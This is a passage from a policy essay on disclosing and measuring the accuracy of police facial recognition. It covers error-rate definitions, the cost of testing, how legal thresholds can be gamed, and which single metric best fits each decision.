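The list covers only measurements of what the product does, so developers who object that it would expose trade secrets would not have to disclose source code, training data or template design. The laboratory has already published such measurements for products from several competing companies. A developer may still have a fair claim to keep an unreleased version confidential, but only until police start using it.

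Police have a better case for secrecy than vendors do. If a force published its watchlist or the time and place of a covert operation, suspects could avoid the cameras. The disclosures on the list are totals, which reveal much less. Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 is of little use to a fugitive who can't see his own score, and covering his face would work at any threshold. If even totals would reveal an operation, the force could give them to the regulator immediately and to the public a year later.

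Cost is a serious objection for small operators. A shop with one camera can't recruit 200 volunteers to test it. It can use the developer's and tester's figures for the software, provided the conditions are similar, and record its own alerts and mistaken confrontations in a notebook. Large operators can spread the cost more easily. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers agreed to further use of their pictures in police evaluations, so it could test several products on one set of photographs and video. But developers who obtain the images can tune their software to them, so the tester should keep some images private and replace them from time to time.

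Testing on the real gallery can also take fewer searches than extrapolating from a small one. Suppose a force wants an FPIR of no more than 0.2% on 16.5 million images. If all probes carry the same risk, the rate on the laboratory's 180,000 images would have to be about 1 in 46,000, and by the rule of three a tester would need about 137,000 independent searches without a false positive to confirm it. On the full database, 1,500 would be enough. The force could run the tester's photographs on its own system, so no custody pictures would have to leave it. This would partly answer Gerchick and Cagle's objection that testing laboratories never have the database that local police actually search.

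People may also game any published figure, especially if the law sets a minimum for it. Gerchick and Cagle imagine a law that allows police to use only systems with a TPIR above 98%. They point to a program from the Japanese company NEC that exceeded that threshold in some NIST tests, but in others produced false positives for Black men at more than three times the rate for White men.

The British results show an even worse effect, because a force that failed a 98% legal test could pass it by accepting more false matches. At the laboratory's test settings, the rule would forbid the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.85, where its TPIR is 97.4% and its FPIR is 0.2%. It would allow the same software at 0.80, at 0.70, or with no threshold, where its FPIR is about 100%.

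Gerchick and Cagle's argument holds against a law that sets a single score, but it is weaker against full disclosure. The disparities they warn about came to light because NIST published error rates by group. Even specialists can easily confuse these rates. One of Gerchick and Cagle's notes defines the TPIR as one minus the FPIR, when it is one minus the FNIR. A standard disclosure form that includes the counts behind each rate would make such mistakes easier to catch.

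Critics also have a deeper objection that no disclosure can meet. A perfectly accurate system would let a government follow people to a protest or a doctor, and critics fear that good scores help win support for that power. A legislature can learn from a completed disclosure list how often a system is wrong, but whether police should have the system at all is a separate decision, even when a force has answered every question on the list.

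### When a decision needs one number

For a buyer ranking six bids, the least misleading figure is the FNIR at a fixed FPIR. The buyer should set the FPIR according to what its reviewers can handle. If a police force expects 150,000 non-mated searches a year and its reviewers can carefully examine 300 false candidate lists a year, it needs an FPIR of 0.2%. It can then rank the bidders by how many enrolled people their systems miss at that rate, tested on its own gallery with its own kind of probe.

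A legislature that insists on a minimum standard should cap the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of the worst-affected group, using the upper end of the margin of error so that a system can't pass on the basis of a tiny test. An operator could meet the cap with a system that finds almost nobody, but this is a smaller danger than it sounds, because police want to find suspects and will complain if they can't. The law needs to limit false matches because operators have less reason to notice them. Searches to find missing people or identify bodies should have a looser cap, since misses do more harm there.

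| Decision | Least misleading single number |
|---|---|
| Which software to buy | FNIR at the FPIR the buyer's reviewers can handle |
| Whether to stop a person after a live alert | PPV of recent alerts from similar places and watchlists |
| How likely a passer-by is to set off a false alert | FPIR for that person's group, at the real threshold and watchlist size |
| Whether to keep a programme running | People wrongly stopped or investigated for each person correctly found |
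| What minimum standard to write into law | Upper limit of the worst group's FPIR |
| How much a match should count in court | Likelihood ratio from images like those in the case |

Accuracy in the strict sense isn't the best choice for any of these. A seller or police force can state the conditions in the same line as whichever number it quotes, for example "misses 2.6% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 0.2%, threshold 0.85, 180,000 images, good photographs".
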